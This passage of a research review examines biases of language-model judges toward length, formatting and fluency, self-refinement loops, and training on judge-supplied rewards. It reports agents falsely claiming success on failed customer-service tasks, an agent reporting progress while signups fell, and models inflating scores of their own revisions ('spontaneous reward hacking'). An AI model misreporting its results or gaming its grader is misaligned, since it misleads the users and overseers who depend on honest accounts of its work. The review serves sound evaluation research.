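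In 16 of the padding test's 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so the original counted as the long answer and choosing it didn't mean choosing filler. Elaboration can also make an answer easier to follow without adding facts, and Soumik's check against human readers covered formatting but not length.

### Two more estimates from 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including all five that Soumik tested. The judges compared 2,391 pairs of chat answers from MT-Bench. They measured length bias as the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict, where 0 means no linear relationship. The highest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The correlation was 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.0011 for Llama 3.3-70B, although both clearly favored the longer answer in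 Soumik's test.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four open-weight models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, and the correlation between length difference and verdict was about 0.25. One of the four judges was GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest correlation in the MT-Bench study.

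The researchers then required each summary to be about 10% as long as its article. A program counted the words and sent each summary back for revision until its length was within 10% of the target. The longer summary now won about 57% of decided pairs, and the correlation was 0.16.

The longer summary's win rate could have fallen from 74% to 57% even if the judges weren't rewarding length. Suppose the judges cared only about quality, and the best summarizer also wrote the longest drafts. The longer summary would win often at first. Once every model wrote to the same length, the best summarizer would still win, but often with the shorter summary, so the longer summary's win rate would fall. A better test would check whether the same model still won each pair after the lengths changed.

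The cause of the remaining correlation of 0.16 is also unclear. If verdicts are evenly split, the average number of words by which winners exceed losers equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the length differences. That average fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, while the correlation fell by only about a third, so the standard deviation must have fallen from roughly 54 words to roughly 6. If length itself caused both correlations, each extra word would have to matter about five times as much in the second test. The remaining correlation more likely comes from an extra fact or the identity of the summarizer.

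### Why the estimates disagree

Differences in quality can hide a preference for length, and MT-Bench contains many pairs in which one answer is plainly better. But this probably can't explain correlations as low as those Norman and colleagues found. In Soumik's sample of MT-Bench, people called 24% of the pairs ties. Suppose length affects only those pairs, and the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of them, which matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's padding score if it never declares a tie. If length and quality are unrelated in the other pairs, the share of all pairs that the longer answer wins is

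$$0.24\times0.7+0.76\times0.5\approx0.55.$$

The correlation between being longer and winning would then be about 0.10, roughly forty times the value measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimate would be lower if answers differed less in length than in the padding test, or if a few were extremely long, because such answers strongly affect a correlation based on raw length. These two effects would still not easily explain a fortyfold difference.

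The result is more puzzling given how often the judges agree with people. Suppose human votes correlate with length at $\rho$, and a judge agrees with those votes a fraction $a$ of the time, with errors unrelated to length. If there are no ties and votes are evenly split, the judge's correlation with length is $(2a-1)\rho$. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 83% of the human votes that weren't ties, so if $\rho$ were 0.2, its correlation should be about 0.13. A true correlation near zero would mean that human votes on MT-Bench are almost unrelated to length, or that the judges penalize length enough to cancel the effect. A calculation that swapped the answers but not their lengths would also give values near zero. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but rerunning the calculation on the human votes would help check. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing from their single prompt and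 measure.

Other studies of ordinary answers find larger correlations. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for training medical language models, two judges' preferences correlated with length at 0.13 and 0.14. Length was measured as the logarithm of the ratio of word counts, so 100 words against 50 counts the same as 1,000 against 500. Restricting the comparison to 233 pairs of similar length lowered the new model's win rate from 58.8% to 56.9% with one judge and from 52.8% to 48.1% with the other. The second drop changes which model wins, but 233 pairs are too few for either drop to be reliable.

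Newer models also favor longer answers. In the medical rankings that Ansari and colleagues collected, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. They compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge and adjusted for which model wrote each one. In six-turn medical conversations, the difference was three places. They didn't adjust for content, though, and a longer answer may include a warning or an alternative diagnosis that the shorter one leaves out.

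On tasks with a known answer, judges can favor concise answers over verbose ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, using concise and verbose versions of correct solutions. An older model, DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose but only 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models chose the correct solution more often when it was concise. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, chose it 85% of the time when it was concise and 71% when it was verbose. Earlier research, reviewed in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), found instead that GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers even when they were wrong.

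Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, controlled for quality by starting from pairs in which people had already chosen the better answer. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash lengthen the worse answer and shorten the better one. Among the cases each judge had originally got right, they counted how often it now picked the worse answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 11% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 23%, o4-mini in 31% and GPT-3.5 in 66%.

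These rates include some changes that have nothing to do with length. Shortening the better answer may have removed useful content, and any rewrite can change a close verdict. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only two percentage points, while GPT-3.5's fell by about 22. The rates may also understate length bias, because Gemini 2.5 Pro screened the rewritten pairs and kept only those in which it still preferred the better answer. That left 291 of 500 length pairs, and the discarded ones probably included cases in which the extra length had misled Gemini.

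The padding and rewriting tests are better evidence of length bias than the correlations because they change length deliberately. They show that some judges favor longer text, but the amount depends heavily on the model and the prompt, so the tests don't support a single figure for length bias in judges generally.

### Human raters also favor long text

A judge trained on human preferences could have learned from people to favor longer answers. In *JudgmentBench*, the legal answers designed to be better were usually also longer. Yang and colleagues then regenerated the weaker answer in 300 pairs to make it the longer one, and had attorneys judge the pairs again. They estimate that about 66% of the attorneys' original above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. It also can't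 separate length from substance, because the regenerated answers may have covered more points.

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had people and models judge the same answers in spoken dialogue. The model judges agreed with people when the differences in quality were clear or the criteria were explicit, but they also showed a length bias.

*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a test of questions about software repositories, compared model and human scores for the same answers. The gap between the scores had a correlation of 0.18 with answer length, which accounts for about 3% of its variation, but it didn't change steadily with length. Relative to people, the models underrated answers of under 100 words by 4.9 points on average, answers of 100 to 300 words by 1.2, and longer ones by 3.1. This looks more like a penalty for very short answers than a simple reward for length, which would have made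 the models least harsh on the longest answers.

Interview transcripts provide another example of that penalty. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 cases in which a model judge and human raters disagreed most about an interviewee's reply. Ten were short confirmations such as "mm-hmm", which the judge scored lower than people did on most measures. Because the study selected the largest disagreements, this count doesn't show how often the judge underscores short confirmations relative to people.

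Noise in human ratings can make model judges seem more sensitive to length than people are. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked people and model judges to rate how wordy 25 models were. The correlation with actual word count was 0.87 for the judges' ratings and 0.44 for the human ratings, but the human averages had an estimated reliability of only 0.31. Dividing by the square root of the reliability, the standard correction, raises the human correlation to about 0.79, so noise could explain most of the apparent difference. A high correlation also isn't a bias in itself, because the ratings measured wordiness rather than quality.

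If people and judges both prefer longer answers, replacing the judge with human raters won't stop training from favouring length. A padding test can detect this shared preference.

### Formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because the same sentences can appear with or without headings, bullets and bold type. Soumik showed the judges two versions of 50 answers, one formatted in markdown and one in plain prose, and presented each pair in both orders. The score is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Under the same prompt, every judge except Llama had a stronger preference for markdown than for padding, and Llama's preference for markdown was slightly weaker.

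The preference for markdown depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions. In creative writing, it had no overall preference, while GPT-4o preferred prose. Headings and lists may help readers of technical answers, so some of the preference for markdown could be reasonable.

Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. That suggests the judges overvalue formatting, but two readers and 30 pairs can't give a precise human standard, and one of the readers also ran the study. Earlier work reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that rich formatting swayed people as well as models.

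Preferring markdown when the content is the same doesn't mean that a judge will accept a worse answer for it. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding formatting to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. They did the same with a confident tone, a cheerful tone, and citations or appeals to authority. The table shows how often judges that had originally chosen the better answer then chose the worse one:

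| Judge | Formatting (%) | Confident tone (%) | Cheerful tone (%) | Citations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 22.3 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.4 | 17.7 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Formatting changed more verdicts than tone or citations did for all six judges. As with length, any rewrite would probably have changed some verdicts, so the differences between columns are more informative than the percentages themselves. A confident or cheerful tone had little effect on the stronger judges, but formatting affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet about as much as it affected the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

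Even a minimal formatting test can be hard to interpret. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) added a single bullet to an otherwise identical answer and asked which version was more faithful to the facts. The result depended on how long the text after the bullet was. The order of the two versions was also fixed, so a preference for one position could look like a preference for bullets.

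### Fluency

Researchers have tested fluency much less than length, partly because "fluency" can mean prose that reads smoothly, text to which a model assigns high probability, or reasoning that sounds convincing. Most recent experiments test the last of these, and many use judges that assess images as well as text.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges assessing an answer to a question about an image, varying the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted verdicts by about as much on average as text written to persuade. A generator could therefore mislead such a judge just by giving plausible explanations for its wrong answers.

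Vision-language judges can also prefer a more informative answer even when the image contradicts it. In the original data of *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge can do well on a benchmark by favoring detail, as long as the more detailed answer is usually right. But training could teach a generator to add detail whether or not it is correct, and favoring detail would then no longer help the judge pick the right answer.

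These experiments don't isolate the effect of smooth prose, because an explanation adds content and an informative answer is usually longer. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a test with the same problem. The test pairs a bare correct answer with a long, well-structured but wrong chain of reasoning, so a judge that chooses the wrong answer could be responding to its length, detail, structure or wording.

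*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) comes closer to testing predictability. When two answers were in different languages, most judges preferred the English one whether or not it was correct. Low perplexity alone didn't explain this preference. The result shows that familiarity with a language can affect a verdict in ways perplexity doesn't measure, but it doesn't show how judges treat smooth and clumsy prose in the same language.

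A direct test would use one right and one wrong answer of equal length, each in a polished and a clumsy version. Researchers would measure how often a judge picks the wrong answer over the clumsy right one, first when the wrong answer is polished and then when it is clumsy. The difference would show how much polish helps a wrong answer. This matters for self-refinement because a revision may improve only the wording, as happened with GPT-4's Yoruba translation.

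## Self-refinement experiments: repeated revision under the model's own scores

If a judge rewards polish, a model that revises its own work may polish its mistakes instead of fixing them. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. Each model revised its own answers and kept a rewrite only if it scored it higher than the previous draft. At each step, the model saw only the latest draft and feedback.

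The models translated 100 sentences from each of Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, wrote short texts that had to include about 30 given words, and solved 100 competition mathematics problems. In translation, each minor error lowered the score by one point and each major error by five, down to a minimum of −25. The outside score used to calculate bias usually came from BLEURT, a program that rates how closely a translation resembles a reference translation. For the other tasks, a program checked whether the text included every required word or whether the final answer was correct.

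Bias grew over the rounds in all three tasks. In the writing task, it grew even while the texts were improving. GPT-3.5 included every required word in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its drafts by the fifth round, but its estimate of its own success rose much faster. After that, its actual success rate leveled off.

### The human check

BLEURT can penalize a good translation for using different words from the reference. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, both before any revision and at round 10.

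| Model | Human score, round 0 → 10 | Model's own score, round 0 → 10 | Reported bias, round 0 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

Gemini's starting scores imply a bias of about 8.4 rather than the printed 9.62, which would make its increase slightly larger.

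GPT-4's bias grew by about six and a half points, almost entirely because the scores it gave its own translations rose. The translations neither improved nor got much worse. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but it had little room to grow because the model rated its first drafts close to perfect. By round 10, its bias was as high as the scale allowed for translations of that quality.

One annotator's scores are a weak basis for measuring the size of the bias, because a strict annotator would make every model look too generous. The growth in bias between rounds is more reliable, because the annotator's strictness cancels out when one round's bias is subtracted from the other's, provided the annotator was equally strict with both sets of translations.

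The earlier Yoruba sentence about mice shows how a faulty draft could reach a perfect score. The speaker has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are, but GPT-4's first draft got the age wrong and reversed the recovery. The first revision changed "rats without diabetes" to "healthy rats" and "he added" to "he clarified". The human score fell by one point and GPT-4's rose by one. The second revision used "non-diabetic rats" and "he elaborated", and GPT-4 found no errors in it.

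Because the draft already had a perfect score, no revision could score higher and replace it. The loop therefore kept a mistake that GPT-4 had partly identified two rounds earlier.

UniEval, a model that rates several qualities of a text, scored the three models' Yoruba translations higher for fluency and understandability over successive rounds, but the translations' accuracy didn't improve.

### How much is selection?

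These results don't show that a preference for the model's own style caused the growth, because selection inflates the surviving scores even when the judge is neutral.

The effect is almost automatic when the judge marks solutions pass or fail. Suppose a model can't solve certain problems, and its judge has an independent 30% chance of passing each wrong solution. The model keeps any solution that passes and tries again when one fails. The share of these problems with a wrongly passed solution then rises from 30% to 51%, 66% and 76% over three revisions, although the judge's error rate never changes.

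Xu and colleagues also ran a version of the mathematics test in which style could hardly matter. They replaced the model's verdict with a majority vote among ten new solutions, and passed a solution if its final answer matched the vote. Bias still grew. When a model repeatedly makes the same mistake, the resulting wrong answer will win the vote, however the solution is worded.

Selecting the best-scoring version can also inflate scores substantially on its own. Hu and Tang measured this effect in GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that rewrite a model's instructions and keep the version that scores best. When the programs chose using only 16 test items, the winning scores overstated performance by up to 26 points in GEPA and 7 in MIPROv2. These figures can't be subtracted from Xu and colleagues' results because the scales differ. Scoring each surviving translation again in a fresh request would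 show how much of the gain was luck. Any remaining inflation would reflect errors the judge makes consistently.

The best-of-$k$ test has the same problem. Three models each wrote $k$ translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest. As $k$ went from 1 to 32, the bias of the chosen translation rose from 8.75 to 20.9 for LLaMA2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE. A neutral judge would also overrate its pick more as $k$ grew.

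Xu and colleagues say this test shows that bias grows in a "self-rewarding pipeline", but they didn't train any model on the chosen translations. They measured the data that such training would start from. Testing whether training on such choices changes a judge requires experiments that update the weights.

### Testing the causes

The paraphrase test comes closest to isolating style. Madlad400-10b, a separate translation system, translated 100 Yoruba sentences, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each rewrote those translations in their own words. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Bias rose for all three models after they rewrote the text. The paper takes this as a sign that models favor text in their own style.

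However, the translations' BLEURT scores fell after the rewriting. The paraphrases may have introduced errors that the models failed to notice, and a judge can miss errors in anyone's text. The paraphrases may also have lost BLEURT points just by moving away from the reference wording. Having each model score the other two models' paraphrases would have been a useful control. If GPT-4 overrated Gemini's paraphrases as much as its own, its own style couldn't explain the overrating.

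Bias leveled off after about the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 but kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion versions. Larger models also translate better and spot more errors, so this result doesn't show that they have a weaker preference for their own style.

Accurate feedback helped most. Xu and colleagues gave the models error reports from InstructScore, a program that compares a translation with the reference. The reports listed each error's location, type and severity, but not its correction. BLEURT scores then rose steadily. The human score for GPT-4's translation of the mouse sentence rose from −11 to −2 and then −1, and the final version gave the mice's correct age and described them as having recovered.

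GPT-4 could therefore fix the translation when the feedback identified the errors, which suggests that poor feedback had been limiting its revisions. But InstructScore had access to a reference translation, so the test doesn't show that another language model would have given equally useful feedback without one.

### Essays and shared history

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found a growing gap between the model's scores and human ratings, even though every rewrite went on to the next round whatever its score. They used 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 commented on each essay and scored it out of 10, and another copy rewrote the essay using those comments. This continued for five rounds. Three people then rated each version using the same criteria as the model, and no rater saw two versions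 from the same series.

GPT-3.5's scores rose over the first rounds and then leveled off at a high level. The human scores rose much less and fell at the end. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, where people also saw continued improvement. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

In one published example, a score rose with little change in the text. GPT-3.5 gave an essay 5 for detail, with feedback that it lacked vivid sensory description. The rewrite changed a wind that "was howling so loudly" to one that "howled loudly" and otherwise described much the same scene. The judge gave it 8 for detail, with feedback praising its vivid sensory descriptions. Single scores in this experiment were also noisy. Later in the series, the writer returned a draft unchanged, and its score for detail fell from 9 to 7.

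In the most informative comparison, a second judge using the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on seeing that history. If GPT-3.5 had been revising the essays towards a style it generally overrates, the second judge should have overrated them too.

Pan and colleagues then varied how many previous rounds the judge and the writer could each see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores were clearly higher than people's, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the criteria in the same way.

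A simpler explanation is that a judge scores an essay higher merely because the writer has followed its advice. That should also inflate scores when the judge is shown three rounds and the writer one, but the gap in that condition wasn't significant. With 23 essays per condition, though, that gap may not differ reliably from a significant gap in another condition. The effect of shared history needs a direct test on a larger sample.

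*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in newer models. They rated the same code as more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn of a conversation than when a user presented it, which rules out writing style as the cause. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an optimizer that rewrites prompts and keeps the grader's past objections in its context may also learn to satisfy the grader instead of improving at the task.

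Earlier drafts can't explain the growth that Xu and colleagues found, because their models saw only the latest one. In the essay experiment, every rewrite went on to the next round, so selection can't explain those results. At least two mechanisms can therefore widen the gap between a model's scores and an outside standard, and neither requires the model to change or to prefer its own style.

### Revision by newer models

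The split between fluency and accuracy has lasted. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had nine models, including GPT-5.2, translate literary texts in seven language pairs and revise them up to four times. The models didn't score their own drafts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored every version out of 100, and people checked the main results. The table covers four of the models, which translated whole documents and then revised them a sentence or so at a time:

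| Model | First draft | Gain after round 1 | Gain after round 2 | Gain after round 4 | Words changed from first draft, round 1 → 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +2.0 | 27.8 → 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.9 | 17.7 → 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | +1.6 | +4.0 | +3.6 | 25.4 → 29.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 74.2 | +4.4 | +5.6 | +5.8 | 34.7 → 42.6 |

The revisions improved the translations, mostly by making them more fluent. In a direct comparison, people preferred the revised version for fluency 98% of the time, but their preferences on faithfulness to the original were much more mixed. After four rounds, DeepSeek-V3's translations had gained 2.6 points for fluency and lost 0.2 for accuracy. When the model revised without seeing the original text, its translations gained 2.0 points for fluency but lost 3.8 for accuracy. Prompting specifically for accuracy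 raised it by one point, so the instructions partly explain why fluency improved more than accuracy.

Tan and colleagues also paired translators with revisers of different strengths. They conclude that a reviser pulls a text towards what it would have written itself, rather than correcting particular errors. The revisers' edits didn't concentrate on passages where the model had low confidence, and they did more to make the text natural in the target language than to make it faithful to the source.

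Answer drift can happen without a judge, because a model can move text towards its own style just by rewriting it. Most of this drift happened in the first round, when GPT-5.2 changed 28% of the words. Three more rounds raised that to only 31%. Over four rounds, the model seems to move text towards a fairly fixed style rather than push it further each time.

On tasks with stricter standards, repeated revision often doesn't help. In *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against checklists, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among models revising without outside feedback, at 31.3%. Most models got slightly worse or stayed the same over the rounds, and commercial reasoning models gained at most 2.6 points. When the models were told what to fix, some went from below 30% to nearly perfect by the fifth round. These results agree with the InstructScore result and come from much newer models.

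Mistakes in earlier drafts can also lead a model to make similar ones in later drafts. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that the accuracy of GPT-oss-20B, one of the models most prone to this, fell steadily as it revised its own answers. When it instead wrote separate solutions and took a majority vote, its accuracy rose. The model couldn't copy errors from one separate solution to another, so the earlier drafts are a likely cause of the decline.

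These three studies show that revision still improves wording more easily than substance. None of them compares a model's own scores with human scores at every round, so they don't show whether the growing bias that Xu and colleagues measured in GPT-4 persists in its successors.

### Agents that grade their own progress

Software agents, which often decide for themselves whether a job is finished, provide a more current test. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program checked whether each agent had made the requested change, such as issuing a refund. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those, or 36%.

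Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result. Qwen3-Max-Thinking claimed success in 79% of its failed tasks, compared with 13% for the model with the lowest rate.

Separate judges were poor at catching these claims. Even the best of five, with its best prompt, ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one only about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases reached 83% on unfamiliar tasks, so the transcripts contained useful clues. Confident closing language made judges rate a task as more likely to be complete, whether or not it was, so an agent could learn to score well with such a judge by sounding confident.

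These were single attempts, whereas Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, followed an agent over six rounds as it edited a website to attract more signups. Simulated users decided whether to sign up using a formula, hidden from the agent, based on features such as page size and the number of steps. Park and Choi ran the loop three times with each of three methods for choosing which edits to keep, and told the agent the signup figures only when those figures determined which edits were kept.

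| What decided whether to keep an edit | Kept edits that brought no improvement (%) | Highest signups reached | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the edits | 44 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The signup count | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, although signups failed to rise in 56% of them. The loop that relied on the agent's reports therefore kept every edit. The last row's zero is true by definition, because that loop kept only edits that raised signups. In three further runs of that loop, the researchers told the agent only whether each edit was kept. Signups still ended at 110 on average, so seeing the signup figures seems to have mattered little.

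In one run with self-reports, the first three edits raised signups from 33 to 47, then 95, then 104. The next three lowered them to 98, 97 and 91, but the agent still reported progress each time. It was equally inclined to report success throughout, and the gap between its reports and the actual results grew because the easy improvements had run out.

On the signup task, the stronger judge filtered out some bad edits but also rejected 37.5% of the good ones. It had no information about which plausible changes the simulated users would reward. On another task, where the judge had the requirements, it made no mistakes. The agent's own reports were still useless there, since half of the kept edits brought no improvement. Missing information, more than self-preference, seems to explain the judge's errors on the signup task.

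The study is a pilot with one agent model and three runs per condition. The researchers chose a formula under which some attractive additions reduce signups, and a different formula would give different error rates. The self-report is also barely a judgment, since an agent that has just changed a page to improve it will naturally describe the change as an improvement.

When an agent revises its work until it reaches a target score, how strictly it grades can matter more than whether it favors its own work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research agents reviewed their own ideas, experiments and papers, and revised them up to three times if the score was too low. At the idea and experiment stages, scores for Claude Code and Kimi Code rose by two to three points on average. Some of that rise would happen even if the work didn't improve, because work that scores low by chance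 is more likely to be reviewed again. When three agents reviewed all the finished papers, Codex was the strictest with every agent's papers and Kimi Code the most lenient, and their average scores differed by 2.8 points. These differences in strictness outweighed any preference for their own work. A lenient agent would stop revising too early even if it graded its own work the same way as everyone else's.

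Developers report similar problems in practice. In March 2026, Anthropic described agents that confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially in design, where no test could check their judgment. Using a separate agent as the grader helped, mainly because that agent was easier to make skeptical. The grader was also a Claude model, and at first it was still lenient, sometimes finding a real fault and then dismissing it as unimportant.

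In Anthropic's design loops of 5 to 15 rounds, the grader's scores rose and then leveled off. Later versions were usually better, but the engineer running the loops regularly preferred one from a middle round. A phrase about "museum quality" in the grading criteria also made the designs look more alike. These are one engineer's observations rather than a controlled experiment.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the separate grader caught significant problems throughout the software the agents built. With the newer Opus 4.6, it added little on tasks the model could already do reliably by itself, but it still helped on the parts at the limit of the model's ability.

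## Training experiments: how answers change when a judge supplies the reward

Training on a judge's rewards changes the model's weights, so the judge's preferences affect every later answer, whereas self-refinement starts afresh with each prompt. The best-known early example is self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues tried in 2024, using one model to both generate answers and judge them.

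### Longer answers under self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They then ran two rounds of self-rewarding. They measured progress with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They also used MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades too, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers.

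| Model | Mean length (characters) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | GSM8K correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 1,092 | 9.94 | 6.78 | 60.3 |
| After round 1 | 1,552 | 15.38 | 7.01 | 59.3 |
| After round 2 | 2,552 | 20.44 | 7.25 | 57.7 |

The paper gives no unit for length, but AlpacaEval counts characters.

Answer length grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. The theory predicts faster growth when a judge's preference strengthens, but the second round also used 75% more training pairs, which could explain the faster growth equally well. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the model's latest answers with the previous ones, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop training, so Claude 2's preferences, as well as the model's own, may have affected length.

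To check GPT-4's verdicts, Yuan and colleagues judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Three of them voted on each pair of answers. Like GPT-4, they found that later versions of the model beat a baseline trained only on human-written answers by wider margins. This makes it less likely that the gains merely reflected GPT-4's preferences. But people also often favor long answers, nobody adjusted for length, and a win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

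The longer answers may have been better. Under the scoring prompt, answers earned the fourth point for addressing the question "comprehensively", although the fifth required that they contain no extraneous information. On tests with known answers, accuracy was flat or slightly lower. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had, and a fuller answer can be a good way to use it.

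Two simple tests would help separate length from quality. One is to ask the starting model for answers of about 2,500 characters. If those won as often as the final model's, training would have added little beyond length. The other is to condense the final model's answers without removing content and see whether they still win. Researchers can also limit length during training and check whether the win rate still rises.

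### Keeping length down while the model judges itself

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) took this last approach with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored each one 11 times, and the scores were averaged. Yuan and colleagues would have paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The new rule first sets up two tiers. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, an answer with score $S$ belongs to

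$$\text{the top tier if } S\ge S_{\max}-\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}),\qquad\text{the bottom tier if } S\le S_{\min}+\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}).$$

The chosen answer is the shortest in the top tier, and the rejected answer is the longest in the bottom tier. The parameter $\rho$ sets the width of the tiers, and $\rho=0$ restores the original rule.

Suppose four answers score 5.0, 4.5, 3.4 and 3.0, with lengths of 2,400, 1,500, 2,600 and 900 characters. The original rule selects the 2,400-character answer over the 900-character one, which teaches the model to write more. With $\rho=0.3$, the top tier starts at 4.4 and the bottom tier ends at 3.6. The rule now selects the 1,500-character answer over the 2,600-character one, which teaches the model to write less, and the chosen answer still has the higher score.

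The paper's main method also trains the model to judge better, but the paper includes a run of ordinary self-rewarding with only the length rule added. Over four rounds, that run's *length-controlled win rate*, which is statistically adjusted to estimate the result if both answers were equally long, rose from 25.5% to 35.5%. Mean length went from 1,943 to 2,005 characters. Training on a model's own judgments can therefore produce answers that GPT-4 picks more often without making them much longer, though GPT-4 could still have been responding to formatting or tone.

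To test the length rule, the researchers varied it in the fourth round:

| Fourth-round setting | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the fourth round* | 1,967 | 34.6 | 34.9 |
| No length control ($\rho=0$) | 2,063 | 36.1 | 34.7 |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 2,005 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| $\rho=0.3$ | 1,806 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Filter at 2,500 characters instead | 1,982 | 33.3 | 32.9 |

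Stronger control shortened the answers and lowered the raw win rate, but the length-controlled rate barely changed. A developer who looked only at raw win rates would have turned the control off. The paper reports that turning it off lowers the length-controlled rate, but the difference is about one point, and a win rate near 35% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. The table is better evidence that the rule controls length than that it improves answers.

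According to the paper, the original rule causes a "length explosion". One round without length control lengthened answers by only 5% in this run, and by 7% in the version that also trained the judge. But that round followed three controlled ones, so we can't tell how much four uncontrolled rounds would have lengthened answers. Yuan and colleagues' model also started from much shorter answers, which left more room for growth.

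### Rewards that don't come from the model's own verdicts

If answers grow longer because a model favors its own style, a separate judge should prevent the growth. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a separate reward model to train OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The reward model, Starling-RM-34B, had been trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers. In the first round, the chat model trained on existing answers that GPT-4 had ranked. In the next two, it wrote pairs of answers and the reward model picked the better one.

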